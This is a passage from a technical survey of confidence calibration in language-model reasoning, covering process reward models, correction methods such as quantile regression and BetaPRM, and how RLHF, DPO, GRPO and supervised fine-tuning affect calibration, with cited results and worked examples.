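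### Certainty in words and internal confidence

A person reading a trace also picks up confidence from its wording. "Clearly" and "wait, maybe" suggest different levels of certainty, whatever the token probabilities are. Gani and colleagues tested whether this wording matches the model's internal confidence. For each step $s$ they compute

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

where $D$ is how decisive the wording sounds, as rated from 0 to 1 by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and $C$ is one of the three internal estimates from the first section. In one of the rating examples, a sentence with "probably" gets 0.69. If the internal confidence in such a step is 0.90, its faithfulness is 0.79. For each dataset, they average the scores across the range of internal confidence that the model actually uses.

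This formula does not include correctness, so a model that expresses 0.9 confidence, has an internal confidence of 0.9 and is right half the time is perfectly faithful but badly overconfident. In the results, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 76% of legal questions correctly but only 6% of the expert-level questions in the HLE benchmark. Its faithfulness, with DeepConf as the internal estimate, was 0.79 on both.

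Scores in this range also make the match between wording and internal confidence look closer than it is. If both stay near 0.7, $F$ will be high even when they vary independently. The step-by-step rank correlation between them was 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with the running average and 0.16 with sampling agreement. The wording of a step is therefore a weak guide to the model's internal confidence in it, especially when that confidence is estimated with the running average or sampling agreement.

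Training on reasoning traces made the models' wording more hesitant without a matching fall in their internal confidence. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its internal confidence, measured by the running average, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained models questioned and corrected themselves more often in their writing, and a reader could easily mistake this style for real doubt.

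Prompting for more honest wording had improved faithfulness in ordinary models, but in reasoning models it raised accuracy and left faithfulness almost unchanged. Toward the end of a trace, faithfulness rose for QwQ-32B and fell slightly for the distilled DeepSeek model.

### A second pass over the chain

Confidence can also be measured after the trace is finished, by asking a model to criticize the chain and then rate its confidence in the answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three reasoning models from early 2025: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second pass ran in a new session and could change the confidence but not the answer.

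In one example, the question was what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The model reasoned from rough biographical dates and answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year is 1969. On the second pass, the model noted that its reasoning relied on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered its confidence to 20%.

A neutral prompt to reconsider the confidence slightly increased average ECE across the three models, while prompts that explicitly asked for flaws reduced it, most clearly on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Hiding the original confidence made the second pass more conservative, which helped on the harder datasets but slightly raised ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate. One would expect this pattern if criticism mostly lowers confidence, since that helps only where confidence was too high.

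That explanation doesn't fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became more overconfident after reviewing its chain, even though it had been the best calibrated of the models at the start. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Perhaps a fluent chain can make an answer look better supported than it is. In a separate test on SimpleQA, longer reasoning also made o3-mini and Claude more confident in their wrong answers. Accuracy rose a little, but ECE rose much more.

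Mei and colleagues scored only confidence in the final answer, so it is unknown whether the flaws found on the second pass were real errors. One of their first-pass prompts asked for a confidence at every step, but they couldn't check those numbers without step labels. They call for benchmarks that would allow such checks.

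## Rollout studies of models trained to score steps

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution between 0 and 1. A separate model, the generator, usually writes the solutions. Systems use the scores to pick the best of many attempts or to drop weak partial solutions early. Researchers can check the scores against rollouts, which estimate the probability of success from each point in a solution instead of judging every step by whether the finished solution is correct.

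### Why people read the score as a probability

The model reads a solution with a marker after each step. At each marker it produces two numbers, one for "good" and one for "bad", and a softmax turns them into a score $r$. Training lowers the cross-entropy between that score and a label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y\ln r-(1-y)\ln(1-r)$$

If the model cannot distinguish between many partial solutions and their labels average 0.3, the loss is lowest at $r = 0.3$. The score therefore estimates the average label, and what this probability refers to depends on what the labels record.

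A score trained on the share of rollouts that succeed estimates success probability. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the score is higher under the common rule that labels a step 1 if at least one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, a step with a success probability of 0.1 gets that label 57% of the time. A scorer that learned these labels perfectly would look badly overconfident if its output were read as success probability. A score trained on labels from a judge who checks each step instead estimates the chance that the step is sound. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one output on a judge's verdicts and a separate output on the chance of success.

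Most of the results below concern Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open scorer. Zhang and colleagues trained it on rollout labels filtered with the help of a model judge, so its score is probably closer to the chance that the work so far is free of errors than to the chance that a model will finish the solution correctly. A correct first line on a very hard problem should get a high score for being free of errors, even though a small model would have almost no chance of solving the problem from there.

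### The rollout test

Park and colleagues tested this scorer on six open generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder contest for high-school students. Each generator produced eight solutions per problem, then eight continuations from every point between steps. The estimated success probability at each point was the fraction of its continuations that reached the right answer.

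Eight continuations give a rough estimate of a partial solution's probability of success. If the true probability is 0.3, the most likely result is two successes, for an estimate of 0.25. But there is a 6% chance that all eight fail, for an estimate of 0, and a 6% chance that five or more succeed, for an estimate of at least 0.625. The standard error is 0.16, so a scorer that correctly gives 0.3 will often look wrong on a single partial solution.

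The noise affects averages much less. Averaged across 400 such partial solutions, the estimate has a standard error of 0.008, so ECE barely changes. The noise adds at most 0.03 to the Brier score, which here compares the model's score with the fraction of successes. The small number of AIME problems, 60, is a bigger limitation, because all the partial solutions to one problem share its difficulty.

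### Scores that run too high

The table gives each generator's accuracy with a single attempt, and the scorer's ECE before and after the correction that Park and colleagues propose.

| Generator | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 → 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 → 0.078 |
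| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 → 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 → 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 → 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 → 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The uncorrected errors were mostly overestimates, and for five of the six generators they were larger on AIME than on MATH500. Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation is worse for weaker generators. The MATH500 results fit this, but on AIME the ECE is highest for the strongest generator, R1-Qwen-7B, and lowest for the weakest, Llama-3.2-1B. If the scores were too high throughout, their mean was roughly accuracy plus ECE, or about 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B and 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B. Perhaps the scorer gives low scores to Llama-3.2-1B's bad steps, while R1-Qwen-7B writes steps that look sound but rarely lead to the answer.

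Llama-3.2-1B has a corrected ECE of 0.004 on AIME, but the model almost never succeeds there, so a rule that scored every step zero would do about as well. Park and colleagues also report a version of the error that weights every confidence group equally, however few steps it contains. After correction, this error on AIME fell only from 0.46 to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.37 to 0.13 for R1-Qwen-7B. The correction therefore works best where most of the scores lie, and the rarer scores, presumably the high ones on AIME, can still be poorly calibrated.

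### Correcting the scores with quantile regression

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues first run the generator that will actually be used to produce rollouts on 500 problems from the MATH training set. They then replace the scorer's single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. A 10% quantile of 0.2 means that about a tenth of similar partial solutions have a success probability below 0.2. Each output starts at the original score, and training adjusts it along with a small set of weights added inside the model.

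The loss for the quantile at level $\beta$ penalizes errors in the two directions differently:

$$\ell_\beta = \beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the fraction of successful rollouts and $\hat r$ is the prediction. For $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.18 when the prediction is 0.2 too high and 0.02 when it is 0.2 too low. Raising the prediction slightly increases the loss at a rate of 0.9 for each partial solution whose $\tilde p$ is below the prediction and reduces it at a rate of 0.1 for each one whose $\tilde p$ is above. These effects balance when one in ten partial solutions falls below the prediction, so the best prediction is the 10% quantile. Park and colleagues use the median to measure calibration and the 10% quantile to make cautious decisions.

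Rollout noise makes the low quantile a more conservative estimate than intended. Suppose every partial solution in a group has a true success probability of 0.5. The 10% quantile should also be 0.5, but with eight rollouts per solution, the observed success fractions vary, and their 10% quantile is 0.25.

Temperature scaling did worse, especially on AIME, as did isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its group. All three convert a given score to the same new value wherever it occurs. If 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of 0.8 on MATH500 and 0.2 on AIME, no such conversion can be right for both. The fine-tuned scorer reads the problem and the steps, so it can learn to lower its scores when a problem looks hard. The simpler methods helped with generators like Llama-3.2-1B,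 where nearly all the scores were too high.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same order on four visual reasoning benchmarks. Average ECE was 0.19 with quantile regression and 0.28 to 0.30 with the other three methods. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the quantile loss, because only the fine-tuned scorer could use the text. Fine-tuning with an ordinary loss might do as well for the median.

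### What an inflated score costs

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, and someone wants at least one right answer with probability $C$. The number of attempts needed is

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}\right\rceil$$

For $C = 0.99$, the formula gives 2 attempts at $p = 0.9$, 7 at $p = 0.5$, and 21 at $p = 0.2$. Park and colleagues set a limit of 64, which the formula reaches at about $p = 0.07$. They used the scorer's estimate as $p$, generated the resulting number of solutions, and kept the one with the highest original score.

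With uncorrected scores, the average budget on MATH500 was 1.04 attempts, about 1/64 of the maximum. The formula sets the budget to one attempt only if the score is at least 0.99, so the scorer must have given nearly every problem a score that high. Accuracy fell to that of a single attempt.

| Generator, on MATH500 | Always 64 attempts | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores | Budget with corrected scores |
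|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

The collapse with uncorrected scores is partly due to how this test used the scorer. The budget has to be set before the generator writes anything, so the scorer, which was trained to spot bad steps, had only the problem to rate. Its input also didn't show which of the six generators would solve the problem, so all six got the same budget.

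Uncorrected scores from another scorer, Math-Shepherd, did less harm. They resulted in about five attempts per problem, with which Llama-3.2-1B reached 32.1%, compared with 36.3% after correction. Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly better with the uncorrected scores (84.4% against 83.5%), on a slightly smaller budget.

On AIME, adaptive sampling with the Qwen scorer's corrected scores used 91% to 100% of the full budget, so it saved little. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy still dropped from 26.7% to 18.0%, which is hard to explain by a 4% cut in attempts. The 26.7%, measured with all 64 attempts, appears to come from a single run on 60 problems, while the 18.0% is an average over 100 trials, so much of the drop may be chance. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 18.9%.

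Beam search is a better test of step scores because it extends several partial solutions at once, scores them as they grow, and keeps the most promising. When corrected scores determined how many extensions to try, R1-Qwen-7B reached 87.4% on MATH500 with 37% of the usual computation, compared with 82.8% for ordinary beam search. These were single runs, and Park and colleagues did not test the adaptive version with uncorrected scores, so it is unclear how much calibration contributed.

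### Predicting a distribution instead of one number

Even an unbiased score can produce too small a budget. Suppose that among problems that look alike, half have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives 7 attempts. But the chance that at least one of the 7 succeeds, averaged over both kinds of problem, is only 0.76. Reaching 0.99 takes 38 attempts. The 10% quantile, here 0.1, would give 44, close to the 38 needed.

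*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) predicts the whole distribution of the success probability and averages over it to set the budget, as in the calculation that gave 38. Quantiles fitted separately can cross, so that the 60% quantile is lower than the 50% one. The paper prevents this with conditional optimal transport, which learns a function that gives the success probability at each quantile level and can only rise as the level rises. The function depends on the scorer's internal state, and a user can read off any quantile without retraining.

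With the Qwen scorer, this correction reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME. The MATH500 figure includes problems used in training, so the AIME figure is the better guide. With Math-Shepherd, the correction made calibration on AIME worse on average, and for R1-Qwen-7B the ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Evidently, a correction learned on moderately hard problems can make calibration worse on harder ones. Ma and colleagues note that their method is sensitive to changes in the kind of problem and can't recover useful probabilities from a scorer that ranks poorly.

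It is difficult to say whether this method beats quantile regression, because the two papers test different versions of the latter. Ma and colleagues train only one linear layer for quantile regression, while Park and colleagues also adapt weights deeper in the model. The papers also report different uncorrected ECEs for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME with the same scorer (0.77 and 0.51). Different grouping of predictions can't explain this gap, because the Brier scores, which use no groups, differ by a similar amount (0.72 and 0.41).

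In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe BetaPRM, which gives each partial solution a Beta distribution over its success probability. The distribution has a mean $\mu$, which serves as the ordinary score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which sets how narrow it is:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With a mean of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.20 when $\kappa$ is 4 and 0.07 when $\kappa$ is 40. The training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded. BetaPRM is trained to assign high probability to that count rather than to match the fraction, so a narrow distribution whose mean is far from the observed fraction gets a higher loss than a wide one with the same mean. An added penalty discourages high concentration when the mean and the fraction differ.

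Li and colleagues use the standard deviation to decide when to stop generating solutions. Their system stops once a low estimate of the leading solution's score exceeds a high estimate of every other solution's score. Otherwise it goes back to a doubtful step in one of the other solutions and generates new continuations from there. On four visual reasoning benchmarks, with a scorer built on InternVL2.5-8B, the system used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

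A scorer can improve decisions about when to stop without a better calibrated mean, because it can learn which of its estimates are unreliable even if they are too high on average. BetaPRM's mean may be worse calibrated than a standard scorer's. When Qiao and colleagues compared the two, average ECE was 0.286 for BetaPRM and 0.257 for the standard scorer.

### Scorer error and generator mismatch

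Qiao and colleagues split the error of a score $r$ into two parts. Let $q_1$ be the success probability under the generator whose rollouts supplied the training labels, and $q_2$ the success probability under the generator now in use. Then

$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2)$$

Suppose a scorer gives a partial solution a score of 0.80. The generator behind the training labels would finish it correctly 75% of the time, but the generator now in use would do so only 35% of the time. Of the total error of 0.45, 0.05 is the scorer's own error and 0.40 comes from the change of generator. More training data of the same kind could remove only the 0.05, because the same text has a different success probability with each generator and the scorer's only input is the text.

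To isolate the scorer's own error, Qiao and colleagues trained a scorer on rollout labels from a large visual reasoning dataset and tested it against labels of the same origin. Its errors scattered around zero on new problems of a familiar type, but were much larger on geometry problems from a source left out of training. They then used a weak generator with 2 billion parameters to produce the test rollouts. The scorer now tended to overestimate even on a familiar type of problem, and more so on an unfamiliar one. This supports the idea that a weaker generator causes much of the upward bias, though the scorer's own error also contributed on the unfamiliar problems.

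Rollouts from the generator in use address the mismatch directly, which may be why Park and colleagues' correction works as well as it does. However, every generator needs a new set of rollouts.

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, avoids rollouts from the new generator. It trains twenty scoring outputs on a shared model, learns how much weight to give each one for a given partial solution, and then shifts weight toward the lower scores. If two equally weighted outputs give 0.8 and 0.7, the shift lowers the combined score from 0.75 to 0.71. Average ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.186 with one generator and from 0.226 to 0.158 with another.

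However, the downward shift assumes that the generator is weaker than the one used to produce the labels, without measuring how much weaker. If the generator were stronger, the true success probabilities would be higher than the scores, and lowering the scores would make them less accurate. The best strength for the shift also varied between benchmarks.

### Why rankings can survive

Choosing the best of several solutions depends only on how their scores rank, so raising every score without changing the order doesn't affect the choice. Suppose three partial solutions have success probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a scorer gives them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The best solution still has the highest score. But a rule that abandons anything scored below 0.5 would keep all three when it should keep only the first. The sampling formula would also allow 2 attempts at completing the first, when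 6 are needed for a 99% chance of at least one success.

Park and colleagues found that a poorly calibrated scorer can rank solutions better than a better-calibrated one. The Qwen scorer was badly calibrated at first, but choosing the solution it scored highest out of 64 raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 75.6% to 86.4%. Choosing with ReasonEval, which they describe as fairly well calibrated from the start, lowered the same generator's accuracy to 62.8%. They therefore use corrected scores to set the budget but the original scores to choose the answer.

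Ranking items by score is reliable only if their scores are distorted in the same way. This is often roughly true of one generator's solutions to a single problem, because they share the problem's difficulty and the generator's weakness. Scores for solutions to different problems are distorted differently, so an overseer who sorts steps from several problems by score may check the wrong ones first.

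Multiplying scores can reverse a ranking even when the individual scores are in the right order, as when the five-leaf answer in the theory section outranked a better direct answer whose confidence was inflated by the same factor. Within a single line of reasoning, even perfectly calibrated success probabilities shouldn't be multiplied, because each one already includes the risk in all the remaining steps.

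## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Nearly every model in the earlier sections is fine-tuned. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token of ordinary text, then fine-tune it in one or more ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to write answers that people prefer, either through a reward model that predicts their judgments (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or directly from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, DPO). In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it receives a reward when a checker accepts its final answer.

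Any of these could change how confident a model is in its steps, but almost all before-and-after comparisons score confidence in final answers. The figures below are also for final answers unless stated otherwise.

### Early findings, 2022–2023

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied pretrained models. When questions listed lettered answer options, the probabilities these models gave to the letters were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size. The P(True) results in the first section also come from pretrained models, which judged whole answers, even the written solutions to GSM8K problems.

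Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on their models after RLHF. The letter probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. At that temperature, a probability of 0.95 for one of two options becomes 0.76. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, tuning had probably made the probabilities more extreme without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

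OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same effect, also using the probabilities the model assigns to answer letters. On part of MMLU, these probabilities closely matched the pretrained model's accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. The report doesn't show how much each training stage contributed to the change.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked whether a tuned model could state a better confidence than its probabilities gave. Most of the models they tested hid their token probabilities, so they drew ten samples and used the share of the most common answer. Their well-known result that verbalized confidence beats the model's own probabilities is therefore really a comparison with sampling agreement. These are the ECEs for GPT-4 on three sets of factual questions:

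| Signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Verbalized, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Verbalized, after listing four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

On SciQ, nearly all the improvement came from making the model list alternatives before it gave a confidence. Verbalized confidence ranked answers about as well as sampling agreement did on TriviaQA and SciQ, so its advantage there was in calibration. The study tested only Llama-2-70B both before and after RLHF, and its token probabilities generally became less calibrated. For the other models, the study shows how to get a usable confidence from a tuned model, but not how tuning affected verbalized confidence.

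Later work qualifies the advice to ask the model for its confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for verbalized confidence. Verbalized confidence better predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it. If the same holds for reasoning steps, a stated confidence of 0.95 may be a better indicator of whether the model will defend a step than of whether the step is right.

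### How fine-tuning could cause overconfidence

#### Preference training

RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the first one higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning changes the probabilities to 0.92 and 0.08. If the reward model just gives the higher score to whichever answer was already more likely, the first answer is still right only 60% of the time. When the reward rises in proportion to the original log-probability, tuning is equivalent to lowering the temperature, which would explain why a single temperature could undo it.

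Reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, credit this finding to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). A model trained with such a reward learns to sound confident. If it states 95% confidence for every answer, temperature scaling cannot identify which answers are doubtful.

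*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration after alignment to "preference collapse", in which a model tuned on human preferences ignores alternative answers that might be correct. DPO had the worst calibration of the four methods the paper compares.

#### Rewards for correct final answers

Standard RLVR rewards only the correctness of the answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. A popular algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at each problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. Here are four invented attempts at simplifying 16/64:

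| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Cancels the two sixes | 1/4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Cancels the two sixes but doubts that this is allowed | 1/4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Divides top and bottom by 16 but doubts its value for 64 ÷ 16 | 1/5 | 0 | −1.73 |

Canceling digits is invalid (it would turn 12/24 into 1/4), but here the lucky answer receives the same reward as the well-founded one. Admitting doubt receives no reward, even in the last attempt, where the doubt was justified. GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, so this update makes the canceling step more probable and the sound method in the last attempt less probable. Token probability would then indicate growing confidence in a wrong step. Over many problems, canceling digits will usually fail and training will discourage it, but this correction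 is weakest for errors that often leave the final answer right.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of reward forces a model to put all its probability on a single solution. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because a model that spreads its probability over many correct solutions gets just as much reward. Every optimal model does, however, put all its probability on correct final answers to the training problems, where full confidence is justified. That confidence becomes overconfidence if it carries over to new problems that the model can't solve as reliably.

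Details of the reinforcement learning algorithm also affect calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while two other reinforcement learning algorithms produced well-calibrated predictions. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group fixed the overconfidence.

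Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the model predicts $q$, and the reward is minus the squared error. When the event happens, raising $q$ increases the reward at a rate of $2(1-q)$. When it doesn't, lowering $q$ increases the reward at a rate of $2q$. On average, these effects balance at $q = 0.7$, the correct prediction. But if all the attempts in a group face the same outcome, the division makes the upward and downward pushes about equally strong. The upward push occurs 70% of the time, so $q$ drifts toward 1.

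#### Supervised fine-tuning

The effect of supervised fine-tuning on calibration depends on the training examples. The training loss rewards calibrated probabilities for the tokens in those examples, so calibration on decisions can improve when each example is just a decision. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reduced the ECE of a very overconfident model to about 0.07 on a question-answering set and 0.04 on content moderation.

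If the worked solutions used for fine-tuning are all clean derivations, they contain no examples of a writer doubting or retracting a step. The model may then learn to write its own steps in the same assured style, including the wrong ones.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives ECE averaged over the six models.

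| Signal | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Self-evaluation, P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Verbalized percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbalized phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

After fine-tuning, calibration was worse for every confidence signal, although accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Most of the decline in calibration came from the tuning rather than the template. The smallest Gemma model had a token-probability ECE of 0.42 and got 42% of the questions wrong, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on every answer.

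The first row isn't comparable with the others because it appears to cover only the answer the model chose, while the other rows cover ratings of all four options. Only one of the four options is right, so an ECE of 0.61 implies that the tuned models stated an average confidence of roughly 0.86.

The same researchers found that models gave an identical answer more confidence when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, which they call an ownership bias. The average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration without retraining. A model that rates its own steps normally finds them in its own turn, so the bias could also inflate its confidence in them. Moving the steps to the user's turn would be easy to try.

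Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers gives similar results. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

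One explanation for calibration in base models starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answers, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But the model has to make this shift from its first token, so it must be able to predict the rough distribution of its answers before it starts writing. That is plausible for a one-word answer but much less so for one that depends on a page of reasoning. Preference training and RLVR optimize a different objective, so this argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them.

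*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions, across model sizes and three ways of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the same family and found the opposite. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ECE of token probability rose from 0.04 to 0.24 after post-training. The conflict may be due to how the models answered, since base models have an advantage when the answer letter is read off directly and would lose it if the test had them reason first.

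Tuned models may also be easier to recalibrate than these numbers suggest. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions after supervised tuning and DPO. Adjusting the model's confidence with the help of a pretrained model, without labeled answers, reduced the ECE to 0.05.

### Models trained to reason

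The evidence on reasoning training is more mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of confidence signal. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME problems. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They describe confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but values this high for long solutions suggest some form of averaging over tokens. The rise may therefore partly reflect more predictable wording.

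In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, models were overconfident before GRPO training and remained so afterward, with confidence clustered near 1. The GRPO models were about 3% more accurate than the supervised ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO-style training makes confidence less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

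Probes give different results. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to further train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics. They then trained a probe on the activations of each version. Arrows in the table point from the value before GRPO to the value after it.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Part of ECE from overconfidence |
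|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87% → 89% | 0.132 → 0.203 | 0 → 0 |
| AMC | 67% → 80% | 0.067 → 0.045 | 0.055 → 0.008 |
| OlympiadBench | 49% → 57% | 0.059 → 0.096 | 0.031 → 0.014 |
| AIME 2024 | 40% → 48% | 0.095 → 0.108 | 0.089 → 0.108 |
| AIME 2025 | 29% → 37% | 0.155 → 0.195 | 0.155 → 0.195 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 33% → 38% | 0.182 → 0.130 | 0.182 → 0.004 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 48% → 49% | 0.336 → 0.154 | 0.336 → 0.147 |
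| GPQA (science) | 28% → 36% | 0.263 → 0.054 | 0.263 → 0.050 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO made calibration worse overall. Average ECE on the five mathematics tests rose from 0.101 to 0.130, but the part due to overconfidence barely changed (0.066 to 0.065), and on MATH-500 all of the error was underconfidence. Overconfidence grew only on the two AIME sets, the hardest of the mathematics tests. Calibration improved on all three tests outside mathematics. These results measure what a probe can recover from the activations, so they don't contradict the finding that token probabilities become more extreme.

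GRPO made the wording of the traces somewhat less hesitant, markedly reducing self-corrections such as "wait, let me reconsider" on AIME 2025. Gani and colleagues found, by contrast, that training on reasoning traces made the wording more hesitant.

#### When reasoning improves calibration

Reasoning training usually improves the calibration of verbalized confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, for instance, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5, while their accuracies differed by only one point. The comparison models were also fine-tuned, so these results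 don't show that reasoning models are better calibrated than base models.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited the distilled model's traces and asked for its answer and confidence again. Keeping only the parts that supported the final answer raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.161 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Rewording phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109. The model's confidence apparently depends partly on the text it has written and is too high when that text shows no doubt. This is consistent with the concern about supervised tuning on clean solutions, although the experiment changed the text and not the training.

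The improvement also doesn't require changing the model's weights. Adding three example traces to the prompt reduced the ECE of GLM-4, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA.

Commercial models show a similar difference. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked models to guess a person's age at death and to give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Life tables supplied the true probability. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, with nearly equal accuracy. The models are different products, so reasoning training is only one possible cause.

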